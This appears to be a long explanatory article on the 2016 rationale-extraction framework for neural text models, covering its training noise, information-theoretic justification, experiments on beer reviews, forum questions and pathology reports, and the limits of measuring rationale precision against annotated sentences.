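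$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{gen}(x)}\left[b\,\frac{\partial\log p(z|x)}{\partial\theta_g}\right] = b\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_g}\sum_z p(z|x) = 0.$$

In the two-word example, the average cost of 0.155 is a natural baseline. With it, the sampled gradients for "gorgeous" all lie between −0.0525 and −0.0475, so every draw has the correct sign. The gradients for "bottle" still average 0.0025 but now lie between −0.0475 and +0.0525. Their standard deviation falls to 0.05, which reduces the number of draws needed in the calculation above from about 1,360 to 400. The noise is still large because the baseline cannot separate the effects of the two words.

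Baselines were common before 2016. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (2014) describes one that adapts during training to reduce the variance of the updates. The baseline may differ from text to text, but it must not depend on the mask drawn. *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* (2018), which applies REINFORCE to a different task, gets its baseline from the generator's most likely choice. For rationales, this would mean subtracting the cost of the most probable mask.

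Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible way to make training more stable. They also suggest that further constraints on the generator would leave fewer masks to explore. Lei's thesis again lists variance reduction as future work, along with distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

The noise problem is worse in a real review than in the example, because a single loss value is used to adjust the selection probabilities of about 145 words. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, attributes the high variance of REINFORCE to the enormous number of possible structures and the lack of intermediate rewards. REINFORCE uses the size of the loss, but not how the loss would change if a particular word counted slightly more. Later substitutes, such as Bastings and colleagues' partly continuous masks, make that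 information available.

The 2016 model learned despite the noise. Its rationales were poor in the early rounds but improved after some exploration. Bastings and colleagues later trained their own version successfully with fixed penalty weights, but when they tried to adjust the weights automatically to reach a chosen selection rate, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

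The choice of loss also affects stability. For a rating between 0 and 1, the squared error cannot exceed 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no upper limit because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.001 it is 6.9, so a single bad mask can cause a very large update. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore computes the generator's reward from accuracy instead of cross-entropy.

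### The maximum mutual information criterion

Later papers usually describe the framework in terms of information theory. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, attribute to the 2016 design the maximum mutual information criterion, the rule of selecting the words that tell most about the label. If $Y$ is the label and $Z$ the rationale, their mutual information is

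$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the rationale, and $H(Y|Z)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For two equally common labels, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the rationale always makes one label 90% likely, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

The criterion needs a limit on length because no rationale can contain more information about the label than the full text. *Invariant Rationalization* sets this limit with constraints on the masks, whereas the 2016 objective uses penalties.

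Training with cross-entropy pushes mutual information up from below. Let $p(y|z)$ be the true probability of a label given the rationale, and $q(y|z)$ the encoder's estimate. The average cross-entropy splits into two parts, a decomposition that *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) also uses in its proofs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y|Z)\right] = H(Y|Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p(Y|Z)\,\|\,q(Y|Z)\right)\right].$$

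The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. Cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as $H(Y|Z)$, which gives

$$I(Y;Z) \geq H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y|Z)\right].$$

Since the training data fix $H(Y)$, lowering the cross-entropy raises this lower bound. In the example above, an encoder that gives the more likely label a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.637 bits. The bound is then only 0.363 bits of mutual information, although the rationale provides 0.531.

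*Breaking Free from MMI* and *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) note that the minimum cross-entropy equals $H(Y|Z)$. The encoder can reach that minimum only if it is flexible enough and fully trained. During training, the generator may select words that the current encoder can use instead of words that contain more information about the label. Even at the minimum, mutual information measures only how well the rationale predicts the label. Chang and colleagues (2020) criticise the criterion because it can favour words that merely correlate with the label.

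Bastings and colleagues derive a different bound from the same loss. They treat the mask as a hidden variable and start from the probability of the correct label $y$ averaged over all masks. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[q(y|x,z)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log q(y|x,z)\right].$$

Minimising cross-entropy maximises the average log-probability of the correct label across masks. Suppose two masks are equally likely, and the encoder gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The average probability is 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. The loss therefore penalises the bad mask heavily, even though the other mask is good. This suits the framework because a user sees one rationale, not an average over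 many.

### What changes with squared error

The mutual information argument fits later versions with class labels better than the original beer experiment, which predicted numerical ratings. For a given rationale, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average rating of reviews with that rationale. The error that remains is the variance of the ratings around that average, so with squared error the generator looks for words that leave as little variance as possible:

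$$\min \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\text{enc}(Z) - Y\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(Y|Z)\right].$$

Low variance and high mutual information often go together, but they are not the same. Suppose reviews with one phrase always have a rating of 0.5, while reviews with another phrase have a rating of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Knowing which phrase occurs reveals a lot about the possible ratings, so the mutual information is positive. But the average rating is 0.5 for both phrases, so the encoder's best prediction is the same for both, and telling them apart does not reduce the squared error.

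Squared error does correspond to a probability model if one assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution around the prediction with a fixed variance $s^2$. The negative log-likelihood is then

$$\frac{(y-\tilde{y})^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2),$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the predicted rating. With $s$ fixed, minimising this is the same as minimising the squared error, and if ratings are treated as continuous, it again gives a lower bound on mutual information. But the bound can stay loose however long training lasts, because a fixed variance cannot represent the difference between the two phrases above. A normal distribution also allows ratings below 0 and above 1. Bastings and colleagues write that a logit-normal distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, would have been their choice from a likelihood point of view. They kept the squared error to stay closer to the 2016 experiment.

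## What did the original experiments find?

Lei and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks: predicting beer ratings and finding similar questions on a help forum. Lei's slides include a third task, classifying pathology reports. Experiments on hotel reviews came in later papers.

### The beer reviews

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where users rate beers. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) introduced a collection of 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers by 33,387 users. The average review has 145 words, and Stanford SNAP, the archive that distributes the data, gives a median of 126. Every review has separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), taste and overall impression.

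McAuley and colleagues wanted a program to identify which aspect each sentence of a review discusses, and they needed correct answers to test it against. One of their example reviews begins with a sentence about appearance: "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention". Of the other five sentences, two discuss taste, and the rest discuss smell, palate and the overall impression.

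They first paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the sentences and checked the results with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of sentences on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers' own labels on only about 30% of sentences, and kappa was 0.11, hardly better than random labelling. McAuley and colleagues then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews, about 9,200 sentences, in around 40 hours, and their kappa was 0.93.

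Lei and colleagues used 994 annotated reviews only for testing. They trained their model on the text and ratings of other reviews, without sentence labels.

### Separating the aspects

People who rate one aspect of a beer highly tend to rate the others highly too. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings, where 0% means no linear relationship and 100% means that one rating determines the other. The highest correlation, 79.1%, was between taste and the overall rating. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one rating that a linear formula can predict from the other, so the overall rating alone predicts about 63% of the variance in taste.

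These correlations are a problem for learning rationales. If beers that taste good usually get high appearance ratings, selecting "delicious" helps to predict the appearance rating, even though the word has nothing to do with appearance. Kane and colleagues tried to re-create the model using only the appearance ratings. They got low prediction errors from every version, including versions whose generator was not learning, and thought the correlations were the likely reason.

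Lei and colleagues therefore built a de-correlated subset for each aspect. For appearance, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the appearance rating from the other four ratings.
2. Calculate how far this prediction is from the actual appearance rating in each review.
3. Pick the reviews with the largest errors first.
4. Stop when the correlation between ratings within the selected set rises sharply.

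Lei's thesis begins with the kind of review this procedure tends to select. The reviewer praises the beer's look, complains that "it gets worse from here", and gives 5 stars for appearance but only 2 for aroma. A regression would probably predict an appearance rating well below 5, so the error would be large. A review with 4 stars for everything would have a small error and would probably be left out of the subset.

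Each subset had 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, about 5% to 6% of the total. Lei and colleagues set aside 10,000 reviews as a development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a model before the final test. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50% after this selection. The precision results therefore cover only appearance, smell and palate.

### Prediction error on full reviews and rationales

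Before training the two networks together, Lei and colleagues checked how well different models predict ratings from complete reviews. Their non-neural baseline was a support vector machine (SVM) that predicted ratings from a weighted sum of features, which were single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Model | Reviews used | Parameters | Mean squared error | Square root, in stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
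| SVM | 260,000 | 2.5 million | 0.0154 | 0.62 |
| SVM | 1,580,000 | 7.3 million | 0.0100 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 260,000 | 644,000 | 0.0094 | 0.48 |
| RCNN | 260,000 | 323,000 | 0.0087 | 0.47 |

Training the SVM on six times as much data cut its error by about a third, but both recurrent networks still had lower error when trained on the smaller set. The RCNN had the lowest error and the fewest parameters, so Lei and colleagues chose it for the joint model.

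To test how much accuracy the model loses when the encoder receives only a rationale, Lei trained the dependent version on 220,000 reviews to predict the ratings of all aspects together, and varied both penalty weights to get rationales of different lengths. With only a small share of the words, the error came close to the encoder's 0.009 on full reviews. It also stayed clearly below the 0.015 of the SVM trained on 260,000 full reviews. However, the SVM trained on all the data had an error of only 0.0100, so any advantage over that SVM would be much smaller.

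Bastings and colleagues later plotted these results with their own. The full text gave the lowest error, so the shorter rationales lost some information that the encoder could have used.

Lei and colleagues tested other models for precision. The model in this experiment selected one rationale for all aspects, and its training set was far larger than any de-correlated subset. Its low error is evidence that a small part of a review can be nearly sufficient for predicting the ratings. It does not establish that the appearance rationales in the next experiment were sufficient for predicting appearance, because the precision results were reported without the corresponding prediction errors.

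### Precision against the annotated sentences

To test precision, Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each aspect on that aspect's de-correlated subset. They then applied each model to the annotated reviews and calculated the percentage of selected words that were in sentences about its aspect. If a model selects 20 words for appearance and 19 are in sentences labelled as appearance, its precision is 95%.

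They compared the two generators with two baselines:

- The SVM extracts the word or word pair with the highest weight in the review, then the next highest, and so on.
- The attention model uses soft attention and predicts the rating from a weighted average of the encoder's states. The words with the highest weights serve as its rationale.

Neither baseline decides for itself how much text to select, so Lei and colleagues made both select about as much as the generators did.

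| Method | Appearance: precision (selected) | Smell: precision (selected) | Palate: precision (selected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Independent generator | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Dependent generator | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

In a review of average length, the dependent generator would select about 20 words for appearance, with fewer than one of them outside the appearance sentences. The attention model would select 19, with nearly four outside. For palate, the generator would select about ten words, with two outside the palate sentences, compared with three or four for the attention model.

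The SVM's precision is very poor, though above chance for appearance. Kane and colleagues estimate that random selection would give about 18%, since roughly that share of words is in appearance sentences. One weakness of the SVM is that it gives each word or word pair the same weight wherever it occurs. If "nice" has a high weight for appearance, the SVM will also select it from a sentence about taste. The recurrent networks can use the surrounding words to tell the two cases apart.

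Attention is the more informative baseline because it uses similar networks and also learns from ratings alone. It trails the dependent generator by 15.7 points for appearance, 6.7 for smell and 14.9 for palate. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that making extraction an explicit part of the model helps. However, the comparison cannot isolate that effect, because the generator also has a penalty that encourages it to select contiguous words. This helps when the annotations cover whole sentences, since the neighbours of a correctly selected word are usually in the same sentence. A fairer comparison would have given the attention model a similar incentive or removed the penalty from the generator.

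The dependent generator leads the independent one by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. Lei and colleagues report one figure per model and don't show how much it varies between training runs. When Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the method, they got precision of 94.8% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate. Their appearance result is 1.5 points below the original, a difference as large as the biggest gap between the two generators. The high precision is therefore reproducible, but the dependent generator's advantage may be noise.

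Summaries of the experiment tend to feature the best numbers. The introduction to the 2016 paper compares the generator's 96% on appearance with 38% and 81% for the baselines. The abstract of Lei's thesis cites performance of over 90%, although palate reached only 80%. MIT News, in *Making computers explain themselves* (2016), reported all three aspects but described the figures as agreement with a human annotator about the basis for a rating, when the annotators had labelled only what each sentence was about.

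### Precision at different selection rates

The more text a method selects, the harder it is to stay within the right sentences. Lei's thesis plots this for appearance, with the following values:

| Selection rate | SVM | Attention | Independent generator | Dependent generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9% | 89.1% | – | – |
| 5–6% | 48.5% | 86.4% | 97.4% | – |
| 11–12% | 41.2% | 79.8% | – | 96.5% |
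| 13–14% | 38.3% | 77.1% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| 15–16% | 36.7% | 74.4% | 92.9% | 91.2% |

Where a row covers two rates, the lower one applies to the baselines and the higher one to the generators, except for the independent generator at 13%.

The SVM is much more precise when it selects fewer words. When it selects 1% of the text, about three quarters of the selected words are in the sentences about appearance, so its highest weights identify appearance fairly well. The attention model's precision is 89.1% at 1% and falls more slowly as it selects more words. Even at 1%, though, it is less precise than the generators are when they select 13% or 14% of the text.

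The thesis plots attention at 77.1% for a rate of 13%, but its main results give 80.6% at the same rate. It does not explain the difference. The ranking is the same with either figure, but using the lower one widens the gap between attention and the dependent generator from 15.7 to 19.2 points.

### Setting the penalty and choosing when to stop

The generators have no direct setting for the selection rate, so Lei and colleagues controlled it through the sparsity weight $\lambda_1$. They wanted rationales that were "neither too long nor too short" and tuned the weight so that the two generators selected similar amounts of text. They chose the length by judgement rather than by a numerical rule, and the choice affects precision. Selecting 16% of the text instead of 14% lowered the dependent generator's precision for appearance from 96.3% to 91.2%.

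A second choice is when to stop training. A model can select quite different words after different epochs, or passes through the training data. Lei and colleagues kept the version with the lowest cost on the development set. They calculated this cost from the ratings and penalties, without sentence labels, so the choice of epoch could not favour versions that happened to match the annotations.

This way of stopping works only if masks with a low cost also tend to have high precision. Lei and colleagues checked this for the smell aspect by plotting both values during training. For both generators, precision started low and rose as the cost fell. The dependent generator generally learned faster, but the two ended with similar values.

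Kane and colleagues saw a less orderly pattern when they trained their version on appearance. Precision stayed flat for several epochs and then jumped, while prediction error on the development set rose. Their explanations include that the encoder had adapted to one set of words when the generator suddenly switched to another, and that the penalties had begun to dominate the cost, so the generator selected fewer words and made fewer mistakes but left the encoder with less information. Their model was untuned and its best precision was only 54%, so this is weak evidence about the original design, but it does show that precision can improve while prediction gets worse.

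### What the selections look like

Lei and colleagues also print several reviews with the selected words highlighted. In one, the appearance rationale covers the beer's dark brown colour, the height of its tan head, its "nice red/garnet accents" and part of a remark about lacing. The model selected "like a more guinness-y guinness really" for smell, and "relatively thick", "very smooth", "not much carbonation" and "not too shabby" for palate.

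These are readable phrases about the right aspects, and some contain a judgement as well as a description. But the model did not select "not terribly impressive though", which ends the reviewer's passage on appearance. A person asked to justify the appearance rating might well have included it. Leaving it out doesn't lower precision, which is measured only on the words the model selected.

### Finding similar questions

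The second task uses questions from AskUbuntu, the Ubuntu help forum. These often contain long logs and irrelevant details, so a short extract might represent a question better than its full text. The dataset has 167,000 questions, each with a title and body, and 16,000 pairs that users marked as similar.

Training makes the encoder's vectors for similar questions point in similar directions and pushes those of randomly chosen questions apart. In the evaluation, the model ranks lists of 20 candidate questions by their similarity to a given question. Half of the 400 lists are for development and half for testing.

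The score is mean average precision (MAP). For each similar question in a ranked list, precision is the share of questions up to and including that one that are similar. If the similar questions rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. MAP is the mean of these averages over all lists, given here as a percentage.

This evaluation uses no annotated rationales. Lei and colleagues assume that better rationales lead to better retrieval, so the task tests whether the selected words are useful, not whether a person would have chosen them. For comparison, they ran the encoder on titles alone and on bodies alone.

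| Input | Words used | MAP, development | MAP, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Full body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent generator, about 10% of words | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent generator, best on development set | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Dependent generator, about 10% of words | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Dependent generator, best on development set | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

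The paper reports that rationales reach a MAP of "up to 56.5%", close to the result for titles. This is a development set score, and the best rationales and the titles are tied on that set. Lei and colleagues chose the setting with the highest development score from many they tried, so the score is likely to be somewhat too high for new questions. On the test set, the same model scored 55.6, 4.4 points below titles and 2.6 points above bodies.

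The paper also states that the models outperform the full body. On the test set, three of the four models in the table do. The exception is the independent generator with the highest development score, which got 52.6, slightly less than the 53.0 for the full body.

Lei's thesis plots the test scores of all the runs, which used different penalty weights and amounts of dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Only 3 of the 21 runs with the independent generator scored above 53.0, compared with 8 of the 20 with the dependent generator. Two dependent runs each selected 32.8% of the words but scored 53.2 and 55.6, a difference almost as large as the best model's lead over full bodies. The dependent generator can therefore beat the full body with much less text, but only with the right settings.

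Lei and colleagues regard titles as an upper bound on what the model can achieve, because a title is a short summary by the person who asked the question. The texts in their printed examples include the title, so a generator could in principle select only that, but it often selected other words. Some rationales contain error messages, which rarely appear in titles but can identify a problem precisely. Selecting them is sensible, although the rationales scored lower overall than the titles.

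Lei's slides include results from an earlier project on the same forum. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, had a MAP of 56.0, about the same as the best rationale model. Lei's best retrieval network, which had an extra round of training on the 167,000 questions, reached 62.3. It is hard to tell whether selection lowered the rationale model's score, because the 2016 comparison has no result for the same encoder on the title and body together.

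### Pathology reports

The third experiment appears in the slides for Lei's thesis defence in January 2017, but not in the thesis or the 2016 paper. It used pathology reports from hospitals including Massachusetts General Hospital. MIT News had mentioned it a few months earlier as unpublished work on thousands of breast biopsy reports. The task was to decide whether a report is positive for a particular finding, so it is the only one of the three tasks that is strictly classification.

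The slides list an F-score for each of three findings. An F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of reports the model labels positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positive reports that the model labels positive.

| Finding | F-score |
|---|---|
| Lobular carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk-producing glands) | 97% |
| Lymphovascular invasion (tumour cells in lymph or blood vessels) | 84% |
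| Invasive ductal carcinoma (cancer that has spread beyond the milk ducts) | 98% |

The slides mention several thousand reports per category and show one example for each finding, but do not give the number of positive reports, the size of the test set, the selection rate or the score of a model that reads the full report. Without the number of positives, even 98% is hard to interpret. If 90% of the reports were positive for a finding, a program that labelled every report positive would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, giving an F-score of about 95%.

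The F-scores also measure only the classification. Lei's slides report no test of whether a pathologist would point to the selected words, although the 2016 paper used medicine to argue that predictions need reasons.

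## What does precision against annotated sentences measure?

Rationale precision is the share of a model's selected words that lie in sentences the annotators labelled with the target aspect:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{selected words inside sentences labelled with the aspect}}{\text{all selected words}}.$$

The annotators labelled whole sentences, while the model selects single words. Lei and colleagues mention this mismatch as a caveat in their introduction. Because of the mismatch, all the words in a sentence count the same, whether they express an opinion or serve only a grammatical function.

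### Two selections from one review

The sample review that McAuley and colleagues printed begins "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention", which has the label for appearance. It ends "Actually, this is a nice quad" (a quad is a strong dark ale), with the label for overall impression. Suppose the reviewer had written "a nice, handsome quad" and the label had stayed the same. Two models might then select these words for appearance:

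| Selected words | Inside the appearance sentence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "brown with a light" | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| "low retention", "handsome" | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The first selection doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance, but "with" counts as correct because it is in an annotated sentence. The second selection includes a complaint about the foam and "handsome", the only word that praises the beer's appearance, but "handsome" counts as an error because it is in a sentence that wasn't annotated for appearance.

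Sentences that cover two aspects cause a similar problem. McAuley and colleagues describe one aspect label per sentence, plus a label for ambiguous or irrelevant sentences, whereas Lei and colleagues write that a sentence can have several aspect labels. If a sentence describes colour and then aroma but is labelled for only one of them, the words about the other are mislabelled.

### Topic and reason

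The labels record what a sentence is about, not why the reviewer gave a rating. McAuley and colleagues treated the two as separate tasks. In the first, a program assigns every sentence to an aspect. In the second, it picks the sentence that best explains each aspect's rating. They had no annotations of reasons, so they scored both tasks against the aspect labels.

Their own model learned one set of weights for words that identify an aspect, mostly nouns such as "head" and "carbonation", and another for words that express an opinion about it, mostly adjectives such as "watery" and "skunky". A rationale made up of "head", "lace" and "retention" would have a precision of 100% but express no opinion.

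Training somewhat discourages such a rationale, because the encoder has to predict a rating and these nouns appear in both good and bad reviews. But the generator can also select the phrases around them. The encoder then gets the opinion along with a lot of filler, and precision is the same as if every selected word had mattered.

Some labelled sentences contain evidence against the rating. Chang and colleagues, in their 2019 work on finding evidence separately for each class, observe that the aroma sentences often mix praise and criticism. They suggest this is one reason their model did badly on aroma. It could select all the words that supported a positive label and still have low recall, because the annotated text also included the criticism.

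Chang and colleagues also tested whether the selected words convey both topic and opinion. They showed crowd workers only those words and asked them to guess which of three aspects the words described and whether the opinion was positive or negative. An answer counted as correct only if both parts were right, so random guessing would succeed one time in six. Words that revealed the aspect but not the opinion could have perfect precision, but workers would guess correctly about half the time at best.

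### When one sentence covers an aspect

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* points out that a beer review often covers each aspect in a single sentence that states a clear opinion. A generator can find that sentence from its vocabulary, since words like "head" and "lacing" rarely occur elsewhere. The selected sentence will overlap heavily with the annotations and usually contain enough information to predict the rating. The paper therefore calls the task "relatively easy".

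*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also introduced a harder version of the task, in which finding the topic is no help because the whole text is about appearance. Many reviewers divide their reviews with headings such as "appearance:" or "a:", which made it possible to build the dataset automatically:

1. Find every word followed by a colon, and keep the patterns that occur more than 400 times.
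2. Extract the text between "appearance:" or "a:" and the next such heading.
3. Treat this extract as a new review, with the original appearance rating as its score.
4. Turn the scores into balanced positive and negative classes.

This gave 12,000 reviews for training, 1,362 for development and 1,695 for testing. A classifier that read the complete extracts was 87.1% accurate, close to the 87.6% for appearance on full reviews, so the automatic extraction seems to have added little noise.

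Sentence-level precision is useless here because practically every word is about appearance, so even a random selection would score close to 100%. The paper instead reports how well one predictor did with the selected words and a separate predictor did with the remaining words. Rationales averaged about eight words, split into four pieces.

| Selection | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
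|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |

The 2016 design chose words much better than chance, but its rationales missed a lot of evidence. If they had contained all the evidence, accuracy from the remaining words would have been about 50%. Two human readers got a similar result when they saw the reviews with the rationales blanked out. They guessed the label correctly 63.5% of the time, and in 43.5% of cases they reported that too little was left to judge from. For the paper's own model, which has an extra network that penalises leaving evidence out of the rationale, the figures were 58.0% and 54.0%.

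In one printed example, from a separate run on these extracts with stricter limits on rationale length, the reviewer describes a dark beer with "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", and the label is positive. The 2016 design selected "dark-brown/black color", while the paper's own model selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing". The second selection explains the positive label better, but both would have 100% precision against a sentence annotated as appearance.

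### Chance level and recall

The chance level for precision is the share of the text that is annotated, because a model that selected words at random would hit annotated words in that proportion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) put it at 18.5% for appearance, 15.6% for aroma and 12.4% for palate in *FR*, which presents a version of the framework in which the generator and the encoder share a network. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* measured it directly for appearance by selecting 10% of the words at random, which gave a precision of 17.75%.

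In the 2016 results, the SVM's precision is about twice the chance level for appearance but only six points above it for smell. The dependent generator's precision is far above chance on all three aspects, including palate, where it is lowest.

Precision also doesn't depend on how much of the annotated text the model misses. The 2016 paper gives no recall, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the reviews contain $N$ words altogether. If the model selects a share $s$ of them with precision $p$, then $psN$ selected words are correct. If the annotated share is $a$, there are $aN$ words to find, so

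$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{psN}{aN} = \frac{p \times s}{a}.$$

For the dependent generator, this gives:

| Aspect | Precision | Selected | Annotated | Estimated recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 96.3% | 14% | 18.5% | 73% | 76% |
| Smell | 95.1% | 7% | 15.6% | 43% | 45% |
| Palate | 80.2% | 7% | 12.4% | 45% | 56% |

The last column gives the recall of a model that selects the same amount of text and makes no mistakes. So the generator's recall for smell is low almost entirely because it selects so little text.

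The estimates are approximate. The formula is exact only if all three inputs are pooled over the words of the same reviews, but Liu and colleagues left out reviews with middling ratings. The 2016 selection rates are also rounded. A reported 7% could be anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, which alone could put the smell estimate anywhere from 40% to 46%.

The method works well where the true recall is known. Chang and colleagues ran the 2016 design on two-class labels in 2019 and reported a precision of 72.0% for appearance at a selection rate of 11.9%. With an annotated share of 18.5%, the formula gives a recall of 46.3%, close to the 46.1% they reported.

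Low recall against whole sentences isn't necessarily a fault. The smell sentence in the sample review has 17 words. It starts with "Excellent aroma", then lists fruits and other scents. Selecting only the first two words would give a recall of 12%, although they contain the reviewer's verdict. Perfect recall would require selecting every "of" and "and" in the sentence. For a short rationale, recall mainly helps check how much the precision depends on selecting very few words.

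### Why selection rates have to match

A method can usually raise its precision by selecting fewer words and keeping only those most likely to be annotated. A method that selects more text than the annotators marked must include some unannotated words. For example, if it selects 25% of the words and only 12.4% are annotated, its precision cannot exceed 50%. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) plots precision and recall for another rationale model on the beer reviews. As the model highlighted more words, recall rose for every aspect and precision fell, most quickly for palate.

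Combining precision and recall into an F-score, here called F1, doesn't remove the problem. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang and colleagues tested their model with rationales of 10, 20 and 30 words. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, reprint the results with the lengths as percentages. For appearance they were:

| Selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
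|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 49.5% | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| 15.8% | 58.0% | 49.6% | 53.5% |
| 23.7% | 54.0% | 69.2% | 60.7% |

F1 more than doubled from the shortest rationales to the longest, while precision changed by less than nine points. The difference between the 60.7% and another model's F1 at a rationale length of 8% would therefore mostly reflect the difference in length.

When methods select text at equal rates, recall is proportional to precision, because the annotated share is the same for every method. The method with the higher precision then also has the higher recall and F1, so precision alone is enough to rank the methods. It still doesn't measure how much of the annotated text each method misses.

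Many later papers report all three scores and set the selection rate close to the annotated share. The model then selects about as many words as the annotators marked, so precision and recall are almost the same. For example, Liu and colleagues' model selected 18.4% of the words for appearance and had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.6%. A perfect model could score 100% on both at this rate, but not at 7% or 25%. A small drawback is that researchers need the average annotated length to choose the rate, so the annotations influence a training setting.

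*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead reports precision when the model selects 10% of the text, little enough that it can avoid errors, and recall when it selects 20%, enough to cover nearly all the annotated text.

### What a score of 96% establishes

The 2016 test was fair, despite its limits. Lei and colleagues did not use the sentence labels to train the model or choose the epoch, so the model could not learn to imitate the annotators. They also compared the generators with attention at nearly equal lengths. The only difference was that the dependent generator selected slightly more text for appearance, which if anything put it at a disadvantage.

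Topic labels also have the advantage that people can agree on them. McAuley and colleagues' two experts agreed almost perfectly. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous, and chose tasks where they expected little ambiguity. Annotators asked to mark the reasons for a rating might well have disagreed more.

Precision can also reveal a failure that doesn't show up in accuracy. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested a generator that first predicts the label from the full review, then uses this prediction to select words. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy was 87.1%, close to the 87.6% for full reviews and higher than the 82.1% for the 2016 design. But precision was only 68.4%, compared with 86.1% for the 2016 design, which suggests that many of the selected words had little to do with appearance.

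The 96% precision for appearance therefore means that a model trained only on reviews and ratings learned to find the sentences where reviewers discuss appearance, which is difficult because the ratings of different aspects are strongly correlated. The model may still not have found the reviewer's reasons within those sentences, because a generator that selected only colour words could get the same score. Agreement with annotators, however high, also can't show whether the selected words explain the model's own prediction.

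## How has the design fared in later tests on beer and hotel reviews?

After 2016, the design appeared mostly as a baseline in papers proposing new methods. These papers changed the beer task from predicting ratings to choosing between two classes, and many added hotel reviews. On both beer and hotel reviews, the scores for overlap with human annotations are far below the original paper's 96%, but much of the difference comes from how later researchers set up and scored the test.

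### Where the hotel data came from

Hongning Wang, Yue Lu and Chengxiang Zhai collected the hotel reviews from the travel website TripAdvisor for a 2010 paper on aspect ratings in review text. In 2018, *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* added the annotations. It used this human highlighting to help train a good hotel classifier from only 200 labelled reviews per aspect, not to test rationales. A model first learned from beer reviews how rationales relate to useful attention weights, then applied this to the highlighted hotel reviews. Highlighting tens of thousands of beer reviews by hand was not feasible, so the researchers used the 2016 design to produce those rationales automatically.

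The hotel annotations cover 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, chosen at random, for each of three aspects. Five students followed a task based on Lei and colleagues' definition of a rationale, highlighting short, coherent text that was sufficient to support the label. They could also correct labels they thought were wrong.

| Aspect | Words per review | Highlighted words per review | Later training set |
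|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 157 | 13.4 | 14,472 reviews |
| Service | 155 | 17.5 | 101,484 reviews |
| Cleanliness | 149 | 13.2 | 150,098 reviews |

The last column gives the training sets that Chang and colleagues used in 2019, when they turned the 200 highlighted reviews per aspect into test data for rationale extraction. They kept the earlier paper's class boundaries, labeling reviews above 3 stars positive and those below 3 negative, and dropped reviews with exactly 3. Half of each training set is positive.

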